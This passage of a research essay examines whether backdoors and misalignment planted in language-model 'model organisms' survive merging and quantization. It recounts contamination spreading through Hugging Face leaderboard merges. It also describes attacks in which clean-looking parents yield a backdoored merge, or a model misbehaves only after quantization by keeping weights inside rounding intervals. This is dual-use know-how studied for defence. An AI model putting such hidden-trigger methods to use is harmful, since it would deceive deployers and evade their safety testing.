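| Llama, second organism | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |

When the organism was merged with a harmless model, misalignment fell much faster than the organism's share of the merge did, and faster than would be expected from the toy model for an organism of moderate strength.

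The narrow behaviour that the organism had learned directly survived merging better than its broad misalignment did. When the Qwen medical organism made up 60% of the merge, 10% of its broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of its tendency to give misaligned answers to medical questions. Across the four organisms and seven mixing levels, the narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging can make a model look safer than it is. Testing with general questions could miss the narrow behaviour that remains, as with the narrow Qwen3-14B organism. At an even mix, however, both behaviours had nearly disappeared.

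They think the narrow behaviour is more durable because the adapter stores it more redundantly. To test this, they deleted random entries from each organism's weight changes without adding a partner. With 60% of the entries left, the narrow behaviour kept roughly 20% to 30% of its strength, while the broad misalignment kept at most about 10%. But when they kept only the largest quarter of the entries in the Qwen organism, 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow behaviour survived. TIES also keeps the largest entries, so its trimming step alone should do little to make a merge safer.

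TIES removed the most misalignment. When a harmless partner model had only 10% of the weight, 48% of the Qwen organism's broad misalignment survived a TIES merge, compared with 85% after linear averaging and 86% after DARE. But when Arora and colleagues merged classifiers from different review collections, TIES left more of the backdoors intact than averaging did. A deployer who knows only which merging method was used therefore can't infer much about whether an inherited behaviour survived.

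These results suggest that the hobbyist in the invented letting-agency example was roughly right, though he had not checked. He averaged four models, so the organism made up only a quarter of the merge, and its misalignment would probably have disappeared if the other three parents were sound. The reply about the blown fuse would have been more likely if he had liked the organism's blunt style enough to give it most of the weight. The merged model would then have kept more of the reckless home-repair advice in particular, because the university group had trained that directly.

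His merge could still turn out differently from the experiments. Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, not complete models. Hobbyists also don't usually scale the parents' weight changes to equal size, so a partner with small changes might leave more of the organism intact. But when the researchers skipped the scaling, giving a document-retrieval adapter just a 10% share was enough to remove both the broad and the narrow misbehaviour. Results also varied by organism. With a quarter of the weight on a random adapter, the Qwen financial organism kept 87% of its broad misalignment and the medical one only 38%.

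### What reconciles the results

Overlap between the parents explains much of the disagreement. Arora and colleagues averaged five backdoored classifiers, each with a different trigger, and included no clean model. The triggers still weakened, and the inserted-sentence trigger fell from 100% to 4.0%. Each model had learned only its own trigger, so it acted as a clean model for the other four. Zhou and Rodolà also merged no clean models, but theirs shared the same broad misalignment, even though they had learned it from different subjects. This corresponds to weight 3 in the worked example, where averaging changes nothing.

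Weak refusals can overlap in the same way. Fine-tuning on many different subjects can erode refusals, so a merge of several specialists may have only one parent that still refuses reliably. This would help explain why Hammoud and colleagues' least safe merges had three parents. It also suggests that an organism is more dangerous when merged with "abliterated" models than with carefully trained assistants, although none of these studies tested that combination.

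The merging weights also matter. On one dataset, the BadMerging attack worked 98% of the time when the backdoored model had a coefficient of 0.3, and 27% of the time when Pawlak and colleagues gave it 0.1. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so the coefficient may not explain the whole gap. Hammoud and colleagues chose their weights by searching for high accuracy, which can favour the parent with the weakest refusals if it is also the best at the subject. Tuning a merge for a leaderboard carries a similar risk.

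How well a behaviour survives merging also depends on its type. A rare trigger that only one parent has learned usually fades in an evenly weighted merge of several models. Broad misalignment from a single model organism fades even faster, but narrow misalignment lasts somewhat longer. Merging can also dilute refusals, which is dangerous because the merged model needs to keep them.

### Parents that become unsafe only when merged

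Since 2025, several teams have built models that look harmless on their own but become unsafe when merged. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier attack, MergeBackdoor (2025), in which apparently clean models combine into a backdoored one. The attacker must control every parent model. Pawlak and colleagues mention other work from 2025 in which a series of merges assembles or activates a backdoor.

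The attack by Chen and colleagues, from October 2026, needs only one malicious parent. On its own, that parent refused all the harmful test requests, with or without the trigger. After they merged it with one or two ordinary fine-tunes, the merged models complied with more than 85% of the requests that contained the trigger. This held for three model families and three merging methods. They measured compliance by looking for keywords in the answers.

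A model organism merged by accident is very unlikely to behave like this. Chen and colleagues argue that the malicious parent's weights must lie very close to the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, and that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to put them there. In their experiments, leaving out either of two parts of their training procedure reduced attack success in the merged models to 12.5% or less. A typical organism also misbehaves before merging, at least when its trigger is present, because its makers want to study that behaviour.

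Some evidence also suggests that merging does not readily create new abilities by chance. Zhou and Rodolà studied activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. An oracle trained on two kinds of question uncovered a secret word that another model was hiding in 23.7% of cases. Oracles trained on only one kind succeeded in at most 9.5% of cases, and merges of them in at most 12.6%. This result covers one ability in one type of model, so it doesn't rule out unexpected abilities elsewhere.

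Testing the parent models is not enough to show that a merge is safe, even when there is no attacker. Hammoud and colleagues tuned a merge only for accuracy, and it gave safe answers to 48.3% of harmful requests, compared with 65.0% for its least safe parent. If an attacker has planted a backdoor, tests on the malicious parent may not reveal it at all. Chen and colleagues ran a backdoor detector on their malicious parents, and it distinguished triggered requests from ordinary ones about as well as guessing. On the merged models, the same detector scored between 94 and 100, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. However, the researchers gave the detector requests that contained the trigger, which a real deployer would not have.

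Anyone who merges models should therefore test the merged model itself, on the subjects its parents specialised in as well as on general questions.

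## Leaderboard merging and the loss of ancestry records

To test a merged model on its parents' specialist subjects, testers need to know which models the parents were. In the winter of 2023–24, Hugging Face users merged the highest-scoring small models so often that even the company's staff struggled to tell what many of the resulting models contained. Some models had apparently been trained on the questions used to rank them on the leaderboard, and users unknowingly merged them into new models. This is the best-documented case of an undisclosed property spreading through merges, and most of the spread seems to have been accidental.

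### Why merging paid

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked open-weight models by their average score on six public tests: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag (everyday common sense), WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). The total since 2023 is more than 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page.

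Merging let people climb the leaderboard with little computing power. In his tutorial *Merge Large Language Models with mergekit* (2024), Maxime Labonne wrote a short configuration file naming two parent models, ran mergekit for about ten minutes without a graphics card, and uploaded the result as Marcoro14-7B-slerp. On 2 January 2024, it was the top-ranked 7-billion-parameter model on the leaderboard. Mergekit has helped people merge thousands of models, according to *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues).

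People also used the leaderboard to choose which models to merge. Someone would merge two high-scoring models, the result would often score slightly higher than either, and other people would then use it in their own merges. One user complained about merges of merges that combined eight or more models.

Hugging Face responded by hiding merges from the leaderboard's default view. A staff member explained why in a thread by gate369, *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*. She wrote that a merge's ancestry was almost impossible to see clearly because there were now "merges of merges of merges of deleted models". She added that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, a model's scores often didn't reflect how well it worked in actual use.

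But the filter could hide a merge only if its author had tagged it as one, so untagged merges stayed visible. Authors who tagged their merges lost most of their audience, as gate369 pointed out after taking first place several times with few visitors seeing it. In *Flagging models with incorrect tags*, a volunteer, adamo1139, went through the rankings by hand and reported untagged models to Hugging Face. The company's own flagging script also marked several models that were not merges, including SUS-Chat-34B, an ordinary fine-tune.

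### The automerger

Labonne later automated the process. *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging* describes his program, the automerger, which drew two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20. It merged them with fixed settings, using SLERP with a probability of 40% or DARE combined with TIES with a probability of 60%. The analysis covers 110 of the resulting models. The most common base model, used in 14 of them, was StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp, which was itself a merge, judging by its name.

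Random selection from the top of a ranking can spread a hidden property quickly. If $k$ of the top 20 models have the property, the chance that at least one parent has it is

$$P = 1 - \frac{(20-k)(19-k)}{20 \times 19}$$

Suppose an automerger picks two different models at random from the top 20 on a leaderboard, and $k$ of those 20 have a given property. The chance that at least one of the two has the property is 10% when $k$ is 1, 45% when it is 5 and 76% when it is 10. If the property also raises scores and survives merging, the new merges enter the top 20 and $k$ grows. Nobody has measured $k$ for the automerger, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

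The automerger kept better records than many people do. It wrote a model card for every merge, listing both parents. But it had no information about those parents beyond their leaderboard entries, and people used at least some of the merges. One merge on the automerger account, YamshadowExperiment28-7B, had about 4,000 downloads.

### How test questions got into the models

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if some of the test questions were in the model's training data. The model can then score well from memory. The contamination may be deliberate cheating, but it also happens by accident, because fine-tuning datasets contain hundreds of thousands of examples from many sources.

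The leaderboard thread *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* warned that two popular fine-tuning datasets contained TruthfulQA prompts. Anyone could confirm this for Nectar by checking the field that names each example's source. Another user then read model cards and listed ten models in or near the top 20 that traced back to one of the two datasets, though two of them turned out to have used a cleaned version. Hugging Face staff tested the suspected models and found them contaminated on at least TruthfulQA.

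The user had listed only models "with traceable roots", so any model whose author had not named its parents or data escaped the search.

The longest chain that can be pieced together from the threads and model cards runs through Marcoroni-7B-v3. The tree below leaves out most branches and most other parents.

```
una-cybertron-7b-v2            uploaded 2 December 2023
└─ MetaMath-Cybertron          merge, December 2023
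   └─ MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling   merge, scored 7 December 2023
      └─ Marcoroni-7B-v3       fine-tune, December 2023; later deleted
         ├─ supermario-v2      merge
         └─ Marcoro14-7B-slerp merge, 29 December 2023
            ├─ distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp   fine-tune
            │  └─ Beagle14-7B  merge
            │     └─ NeuralBeagle14-7B           fine-tune
            └─ NeuralMarcoro14-7B                fine-tune
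               └─ Turdus       fine-tune, 2024
                  └─ Marcoroni-7b-DPO-Merge      merge
                     └─ MarcMistral-7B           merge
```

Scores rose quickly at the top of this tree. In the *Model Card for una-cybertron-7b-v2-bf16* (2023), the user fblgit claimed first place among 7-billion-parameter models on 5 December with an average score of 69.67. Two merges later, *MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling* averaged 71.35. The account AIDC-ai-business fine-tuned that model into Marcoroni-7B-v3, which led with about 72.5 and outscored every 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

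### Where the contamination entered

rishiraj's *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* gives the most detailed account of the episode. It starts the chain with una-cybertron, but the evidence against that model is weak. Another user pointed out in the same thread that Hugging Face had flagged a different version of una-cybertron, not version 2. The page for fblgit's *una-cybertron-7b-v2-bf16* (2023) also lists the cleaned copy of the ultrafeedback data, which had the TruthfulQA prompts removed.

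Marcoroni-7B-v3 is a more likely source. Its makers wrote in *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3* that they had trained it partly on Nectar and on another version of ultrafeedback, after removing possible duplicates. Its TruthfulQA score was about five points above its parent's. A user who had privately tested more than 20 models of this type found the jump implausible because an ancestor had already received the same kind of training. The parent may also have been contaminated, because half of it was Starling, a model from the group that published Nectar.

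None of this proves that Marcoroni-7B-v3 was contaminated. Hugging Face asked its makers for more information and waited, and then the model disappeared from the hub. Staff marked its results as deleted and closed the discussion without deciding whether it was contaminated. They usually do not flag deleted models, since these no longer appear on the leaderboard, but the model's descendants were still listed there.

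One of them was Labonne's Marcoro14-7B-slerp. He had already written in his tutorial that readers could safely assume the model was contaminated, and had advised them to merge only models that were not merges. When another user traced two of his later models, Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B, back to Marcoroni-7B-v3, he asked Hugging Face to flag all the affected models, including his own. "I'm embarrassed I inadvertently spread contaminated models", he wrote. He still wanted them to stay on the hub because they seemed to work better than the uncontaminated ones.

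Other users agreed that the models were useful. For fantasy games, one preferred a contaminated 7-billion-parameter model to anything else he had tried. The contamination mainly affected the scores. A user who privately tested models guessed that this model deserved about 66 points instead of 75.

Labonne's merge kept its inflated reputation after the argument. Featherless, an inference host, offers the merge to its customers. The summary at the top of Featherless' *Marcoro14-7B-slerp* (2023) mentions the model's high leaderboard rank and recommends it for tasks that need robust analysis, but does not mention contamination. Featherless also lists the last model in the tree, as its *MarcMistral-7B Overview* shows.

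### How people found it

The people who raised the alarm started by looking inside datasets, questioning scores that seemed too high for a small model, and following links between model cards, rather than by examining weights. Hugging Face's detection tool was used later. It had to compare each suspect model with a reference model, so testers needed to know something about the suspect model's ancestry to run the tool properly.

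The tool also could not show who was responsible. In *[FLAG] fblgit/una-xaberius-34b-v1beta*, staff reported a 99% chance that this larger model by fblgit was contaminated with GSM8K. He replied that he had added no data. He also ran the test on the model's parent and reported contamination there too. Some users wanted the flag removed because the contamination appeared to be inherited. Others answered that whoever merges or fine-tunes a model should check what it is made from, and that excusing ignorance would encourage people to use contaminated parents on purpose. The second group had the better argument from the perspective of people using the model, because inherited contamination misleads them as much as new contamination does.

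### Garrulus, a research model with a warning

One case is much closer to a leaked model organism, because Daniel Hromada of UDK dot AI deliberately and openly contaminated a model to study the effect. He wrote in fblgit's thread *so whats the hypothesis?* that he had taken the leaderboard's top model and trained it on 1,200 slightly modified Winograd schemas, the type of pronoun puzzle that WinoGrande is based on. He used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. The new model, Garrulus, scored higher than the original on WinoGrande and three other tests.

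Hromada was new to the site and did not know what a flag was. HDiffusion, in *[ flag ] udkai/Garrulus*, asked Hugging Face to flag udkai/Garrulus so that nobody would use or merge it by mistake, and staff did so. Someone merged it anyway. A user reported the new merge in *flagged udkai/Garrulus (academic purposes)* and added that its owner did not know how flagging worked. SimSim93 told the owner in *Report* about the contaminated parent, and the owner agreed at once that the merge needed a flag.

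Hromada also published a second model, Turdus, which he described as a less contaminated version. The comparison on its model card, Hromada (2024), *Turdus*, leaves out WinoGrande and gives these scores.

| Model | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralMarcoro14-7B, the parent | 71.42 | 87.59 | 64.84 | 65.64 | 70.74 | 72.05 |
| Turdus | 73.38 | 88.56 | 64.52 | 67.11 | 67.70 | 72.25 |

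Three scores rose and two fell, so the average hardly changed. Hromada asked readers to consider this before flagging the model. But the parent descended from Marcoroni-7B-v3, so Turdus may have inherited a second contamination, which is not on the card. A researcher who starts from a popular merge can document the defect he adds without knowing about any the model already had.

MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, found merges of both models throughout the rankings. NexoNimbus-7B was made from Garrulus, and another user had already merged NexoNimbus-7B into test2_3, whose name identifies neither model. At the time, every 7-billion-parameter model that scored above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. MichaelKarpe could establish this only because several authors had disclosed their models' parents. Staff then flagged the models he had listed.

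Garrulus therefore meets most of the conditions for leakage. A researcher planted a known property in a model and published it with an honest description, and other people built on it. The warning was one click away from each direct descendant and two clicks away from test2_3.

### Why misalignment would spread less

People merged Garrulus because it scored well, partly as a result of contamination. Contamination made a model more likely to be merged by raising its rank, but misalignment does not raise a model's score. A model with emergent misalignment that lies about facts should even lose points on TruthfulQA. The automerger drew only from the top 20 models, so it could not have picked a model organism ranked below them.

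A well-hidden backdoor could still have spread if the model carrying it scored well. PoisonGPT and TNG's sleeper agent both performed about as well as the models they were made from, so modifying a top-ranked leaderboard model in the same way would probably have produced another high scorer. An attacker would naturally start from a top-ranked model, and Hromada did so for research, but the makers of model organisms usually start from an official release.

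Merging would also have weakened misalignment more than contamination. Many of the contaminated parents had probably learned from the same test questions, so their weight changes may have overlapped, and averaging would then have preserved them. Users on the threads suspected something like this when they saw scores climb with every merge, though nobody tested it. A behaviour from a single ancestor would not be reinforced by the other parents in this way. The path from Marcoroni-7B-v3 to MarcMistral-7B includes three merges, and if each had mixed two parents evenly, only an eighth of Marcoroni's task vector would remain. In experiments by Zhou and Rodolà, a single even merge with a harmless partner removed almost all of a model organism's broad misalignment.

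The episode is therefore poor evidence that misaligned behaviour would survive such a chain, but much better evidence of what happens to the ancestry records.

### How the hub records ancestry

The hub uses the base_model field to draw a model tree on each model's page. The merge tag shows that a model is a merge but doesn't name its parents. Uploaders can leave out both the field and the tag.

A model's ancestry may be recorded late, as it was for Q-bert's *MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling*. The repository's history shows that a Hugging Face employee, not the author, proposed the merge tag about a month after the upload. A later copy of the repository shows that another user added the base_model entries. By then the model already had several generations of descendants.

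The field also lists only direct parents. The card for *Merged-AGI-7B* names MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling and one other model. A reader has to open the first parent's card to find MetaMath-Cybertron, and then a third card to find una-cybertron. People can leave the same gap even when they answer in good faith. In a thread that traced MistralTrix to two flagged models, *[FLAG] CultriX/MistralTrix-v1*, users asked its author about contamination. He fully described his own work, naming the model he had fine-tuned and the dataset he had used, but the flagged models were one generation further back.

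A search for a model's ancestors ends wherever someone left the parent-model field empty or deleted a model. Labonne's model card for *Marcoro14 7B slerp* still gives the full merge recipe, but the first parent listed, Marcoroni-7B-v3, is no longer on the hub.

A long chain of models is likely to have a gap in its record even if most uploaders name the parent. There are eight steps from una-cybertron to MarcMistral-7B. If each uploader independently had a 90% chance of naming the parent, the full chain would be on record only 43% of the time. The real naming rate is probably lower than 90%, since most models on the hub have no named parent, although some of these have no parent to name. Parents may be recorded more often for merges, because tools such as Labonne's notebook fill in the model card automatically.

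Missing links also affect the large-scale statistics. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from recorded parents, so one missing record splits a family into two smaller, shallower ones. The five generations they counted below IBM's Granite 3.1 are therefore best read as a minimum.

### Why stricter rules did not fix the records

The leaderboard's staff called this a metadata problem and began to require a licence and a model card of a minimum length with each submission. They could not find a way to make people truthfully declare their models' parent models or training data.

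Even requiring a card could backfire. The makers of Marcoroni-7B-v3 said they noticed the rule only when they submitted their model, so to save time they copied version 2's card and changed the version number. They replaced it once the model was ranking high and they realised that people would read it. A check for the presence of a card would have passed both the copy and its replacement.

Closer scrutiny also gave model authors a reason to disclose less. adamo1139 noticed that people whose models were probably merged or contaminated had begun to leave out the details. When asked about the data behind WestLake-7B-v2, a high-scoring model, its author dismissed the questions by calling the method proprietary. The staff member who replied thought large developers had set the example by sharing less and less about their own models.

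Hugging Face kept the flags in a list inside the leaderboard's code, where a staff member added each model by hand, as in Habib's *flag model*. A flag could warn people reading the leaderboard, but it did not change the model card, and a merge did not inherit it. One user proposed putting a warning on every contaminated model's own card. Reporting was also slow for a new user who wanted to list Turdus's relatives, because they could post only once every 24 hours.

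The problem recurred on the leaderboard's second version, where fblgit complained in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that people were submitting models as unmerged even though the descriptions called them merges. He had been the target of similar complaints a year earlier.

### Merging after the leaderboard

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the six tests with harder ones, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. It dropped TruthfulQA, so a model that lied about facts would not have lost points there. The company now lists the leaderboard as archived, and the automerger has stopped running.

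Merging has continued without the leaderboard, and taste seems to have become a stronger motive. The hobbyist Tarek07 keeps a separate account for trial merges of 70-billion-parameter Llama models, one of which has "Prose" in its name, and describes them as experiments and parts of larger merges. Undi, another hobbyist, has a 2024 page called *MergeFuel* for models published only to be merged into others. Two accounts are too few to represent the community, but both add intermediate generations of models that few people will ever examine.

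Taste could also affect which models people choose to merge. Exam scores give nobody a reason to pick a misaligned parent, but someone merging models for fiction may want a blunt or sinister voice. A model organism with that voice would then have an advantage it didn't have on the leaderboard, as in the invented example, where the hobbyist chose one for its style.

No one has found a known backdoored research model in the leaderboard's archived results. This is weak evidence that none was ever there, because a renamed derivative would look like any other entry. It is also weak evidence about the present, because most published model organisms date from 2025 and 2026, after the boom in leaderboard merges.

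## What quantization preserves and what it can change

People who run a merge or fine-tune on their own computers usually use a quantized copy, so a planted behaviour has to survive rounding to reach them. It probably will in most cases, because rounding changes each weight only a little, and a behaviour that depends on many weights stays nearly the same on average. The few published tests on backdoors mostly support this, although none appears to cover a released model organism. Quantization can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, and attackers can build models that misbehave only after someone quantizes them.

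### Rounding to a grid

The simplest method replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid:

$$\hat{w} = s\cdot\text{round}(w/s)$$

Here $s$ is the step, the distance between neighbouring grid points. The file stores the whole number $\text{round}(w/s)$ together with $s$, and the program that runs the model multiplies them. Every weight within the grid's range is at most half a step from a grid point, so the error is at most $s/2$.

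The step depends on the number of bits, $b$. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) uses a common rule that sets the step to the largest absolute weight divided by $2^{b-1}-1$. If the largest absolute weight is 0.07, the step is 0.01 at 4 bits and about 0.00055 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, a weight of 0.0237 rounds to 0.02.

One unusually large weight can make this scheme less precise for all the others. If a weight of 0.7 shares a grid with thousands of small ones, the 4-bit step rises to 0.1, and every weight smaller than 0.05 in magnitude rounds to zero. GGUF files limit this error by dividing the weights into blocks, each with its own step. In the simple Q4_0 type, a block contains 32 weights and one 16-bit scale, an average of 4.5 bits per weight. The newer Q4_K type groups eight such blocks, stores their scales at lower precision, and gives each block an offset so that its grid need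 not be centred on zero.

GPTQ and AWQ, two other widely used methods, also need calibration data, which is a small sample of text that the quantization program runs through the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, give the usual aim of such methods, which is to keep each layer's output on this sample close to the original by minimising

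$$\lVert WX-\widehat{W}X\rVert_2^2$$

where $X$ holds the layer's inputs. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to make up for the error so far. AWQ rescales the weights that receive the largest inputs so that rounding affects them less. The sample will almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, and it may not contain any harmful requests either. Neither method then checks how rounding has changed the model's response to them.

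### Whether rounding erases a small planted change

Rounding weights to 4 bits does not fully undo fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning often changes each weight by much less than a 4-bit step. Most weights round to the same grid point as before. But a few lie so close to the edge of their rounding interval that the small change pushes them over, and their rounded values move by a whole step.

Suppose a weight lies at $w = s(k+u)$, where $k$ is the nearest whole number and $u$ is between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. Adding a planted shift $\delta$, smaller than $s$, moves the rounded weight up one step only if $u+\delta/s$ reaches $\tfrac12$. If the weights are spread evenly within their intervals, then

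$$P(\text{moves}) = \frac{\delta}{s}, \qquad \text{average change} = \frac{\delta}{s}\cdot s = \delta$$

The average change equals the original shift. What rounding adds is noise, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\delta(s-\delta)}$ per weight.

If a row has 4,096 weights and a 4-bit step of 0.01, and each weight is shifted by 0.0005 before rounding, about 205 of the rounded weights move by 0.01 and the other 3,891 don't change. The total change is about 2.05, the same as before rounding. If the trigger feeds an input of +1 or −1 to each weight, and each planted shift has the same sign as its input, all the shifts push the row's output in one direction.

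| | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step, if the largest weight is 0.07 | 0.00055 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Weights that move to another grid point | 91% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Average planted change in the output | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Typical noise in that change | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Typical rounding error in the rest of the output | 0.01 | 0.18 | 1.3 |

At 4 bits, the noise in a single weight is more than four times as large as the shift. Over the whole row, the noise is only about 7% of the total shift, because the shifts add up while the random errors largely cancel.

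Rounding affects a task vector much as DARE does when it deliberately thins the vector before merging. In the 4-bit example, rounding in effect deletes 95% of the entries and multiplies the others by 20. In Zhou and Rodolà's merges, DARE kept about as much misalignment as plain averaging, which gives the derivation some support, although they may have deleted a smaller share of the entries.

The derivation fails if the weights aren't spread evenly. Suppose someone adds an adapter to weights already on a 4-bit grid, then rounds the result to the same grid. Every weight starts in the middle of its interval, so any shift smaller than half a step disappears. The averaging also works only over many weights. If the planted behaviour depended on ten shifts of 0.0005, there would be a 60% chance that rounding erased all ten.

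At very low bit widths, the errors in the rest of the output become the main problem. In the 2-bit column they are more than half as large as the planted change, and they accumulate from layer to layer. Most weights also round to zero, so the assumption of an even spread is less accurate. Rounding this coarsely may well destroy a planted behaviour, but it is likely to damage the model's ordinary abilities too. The derivation is only approximate for GPTQ and AWQ, which don't round each weight independently.

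Many organisms are available as adapters. If a user quantizes the base model but not the adapter, the planted change stays exactly as its maker trained it, and none of the above applies. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, write this arrangement as $Q(W)+\Delta W$, where $Q(W)$ is the rounded base and $\Delta W$ is the adapter's change.

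### Why "forgotten" knowledge returns

The best evidence that quantization can undo a change made by training comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something, such as the text of a book. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) compared unlearned models before and after plain 4-bit rounding. At full precision, models unlearned with methods that also tried to preserve their usefulness retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After rounding, they retained 83%. The rounding seems to have largely undone a small change to the weights.

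The usual explanation for why quantization can undo unlearning is that the original and edited versions of a weight round to the same value. *QUAIL* (2026) argues that if this happens to enough weights, the quantized unlearned model becomes indistinguishable from the quantized original. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) adds that 8-bit rounding can often preserve changes that 4-bit rounding erases, because its steps are smaller. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measures the share of edited weights that still differ from the originals after rounding, and finds that more edits survive if training concentrates them in a few layers.

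But this explanation is incomplete, because the number of unchanged weights doesn't measure how far the others move. In the 4-bit example, only 5% of the edits survive rounding, but those weights move far enough to preserve the average change. The two rounded rows are about 4.5 times as far apart as the originals, though most of that distance is noise.

A more likely reason is that unlearning often suppresses knowledge through a small change that has to be quite precise, so noise can be enough to bring the knowledge back. A strongly trained behaviour can withstand more noise. If this is right, quantization should affect a planted behaviour less than it affects an attempt to remove one. No one seems to have tested this directly.

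Fine-tuning may only suppress a leaked model organism's misbehaviour, as pirate training did with the sleeper models. If quantization then disturbs the effects of fine-tuning more than those of the original training, the model's 4-bit copy could start to misbehave again without anyone intending it.

### Measured effects on refusals

Ordinary quantization can reduce a model's refusals without any obvious loss of quality. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models of up to 7 billion parameters in seven GGUF types and, where available, in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions. In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while a standard measure of text quality fell by less than two points or rose. The largest drops in refusals were in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but both 4-bit copies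 of Mistral 7B also dropped by more than 12 points.

GGUF copies changed much less. At Q4_K_M and above, the refusal rate never moved by more than 2.7 points, according to the language model that judged the answers. At Q2_K, the coarsest type, it moved by up to 16.4 points. A second judge relabelled 11,470 of the answers and agreed with the first on about 90% of them. Its labels did not clear any of the copies that Kadadekar had classed as dangerous.

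Rounding alone may not have caused the largest losses. The small Llama model's quality score rose by more than eight points in both 4-bit copies, and rounding wouldn't normally improve a model that much. Something else may have differed between the versions, such as the software that ran them. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found much smaller effects with the same two methods. In English tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers 83.3% of the time at full precision, 80.6% with AWQ and 78.7% with GPTQ. Gemma-7B scored slightly higher after quantization.

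In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 300 prompts from each of several benchmarks and found that plain 4-bit rounding did more harm than AWQ.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Complied with unsafe requests | Complied with requests to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 14.7% | 42.7% |
| 8-bit | 13.3% | 47.0% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% |
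| 4-bit, plain rounding | 19.0% | 53.7% |

With 300 prompts, only the 11-point rise in the last column is clearly larger than chance would explain. The study also shows that a damaged model can easily look unsafe. In a version with 1.7 billion parameters, plain 4-bit rounding appeared to raise compliance with unsafe requests from 56.7% to 77.6%, but 42% of the quantized model's answers were repetitive loops, compared with 3% at full precision. In one, the model responded to a request for insults by repeating that it was not "insinuating" anyone.

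These results differ on which method is safest, and model size seems to matter as much as method. But they all show that good scores on ordinary tasks are not enough to establish that quantization has preserved a model's refusals. Kadadekar compared quality and safety scores in 36 ways, and in each the relationship was positive for some models and negative for others.

### Measured effects on planted behaviour

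Tests on backdoors in language models are scarcer. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) compares quantization with other defences. The attack success rates for a backdoor called SleeperAgent were as follows.

| Model | No defence | After quantization | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87% | 81% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 52% | 56% |
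| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 78% | 1% |

Quantization barely weakened the backdoor in two of the models. In the third, it weakened the backdoor about as much as fine-tuning did, but the trigger still worked more than half the time. Quantization is not a reliable way to remove a backdoor, although researchers test it for that purpose, as in the benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (2024).

Pandey and Ye found that a backdoor in an image classifier can survive quantization even when accuracy falls sharply. They used a small white square as the trigger and simulated 4-bit rounding. In a model that recognises traffic signs, the attack success rate stayed above 99% and accuracy hardly changed. In a model that sorts everyday pictures, accuracy on clean images fell from 90.8% to 52.7%, while the trigger still worked 91% of the time. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) found that quantizing models that process both images and text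 either left the planted backdoor working or ruined the model on clean inputs.

No published study appears to have measured emergent misalignment before and after quantization, or to have quantized a released model organism and checked whether its behaviour survived. The derivation suggests that a strongly trained organism would behave much the same at 8 bits and usually at 4. In the invented letting-agency example, the GGUF file would probably be about as safe as the merge it came from, and most of the reduction in risk would have come from merging. Testing this prediction would take little compute, since many organisms are small enough for one graphics card.

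### Models that misbehave only once quantized

In the cases above, the behaviour was already present at full precision, but an attacker can also build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantization. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest grid point, so a weight can vary by up to half a step either side of that point without changing the result. A harmless model and a harmful one can therefore have the same quantized copy.

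Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that quantization attacks also work on GGUF, whose more complicated rounding had blocked earlier ones. They tested three language models and nine GGUF types. The full-precision and quantized versions differed by 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content of the attacker's choice, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

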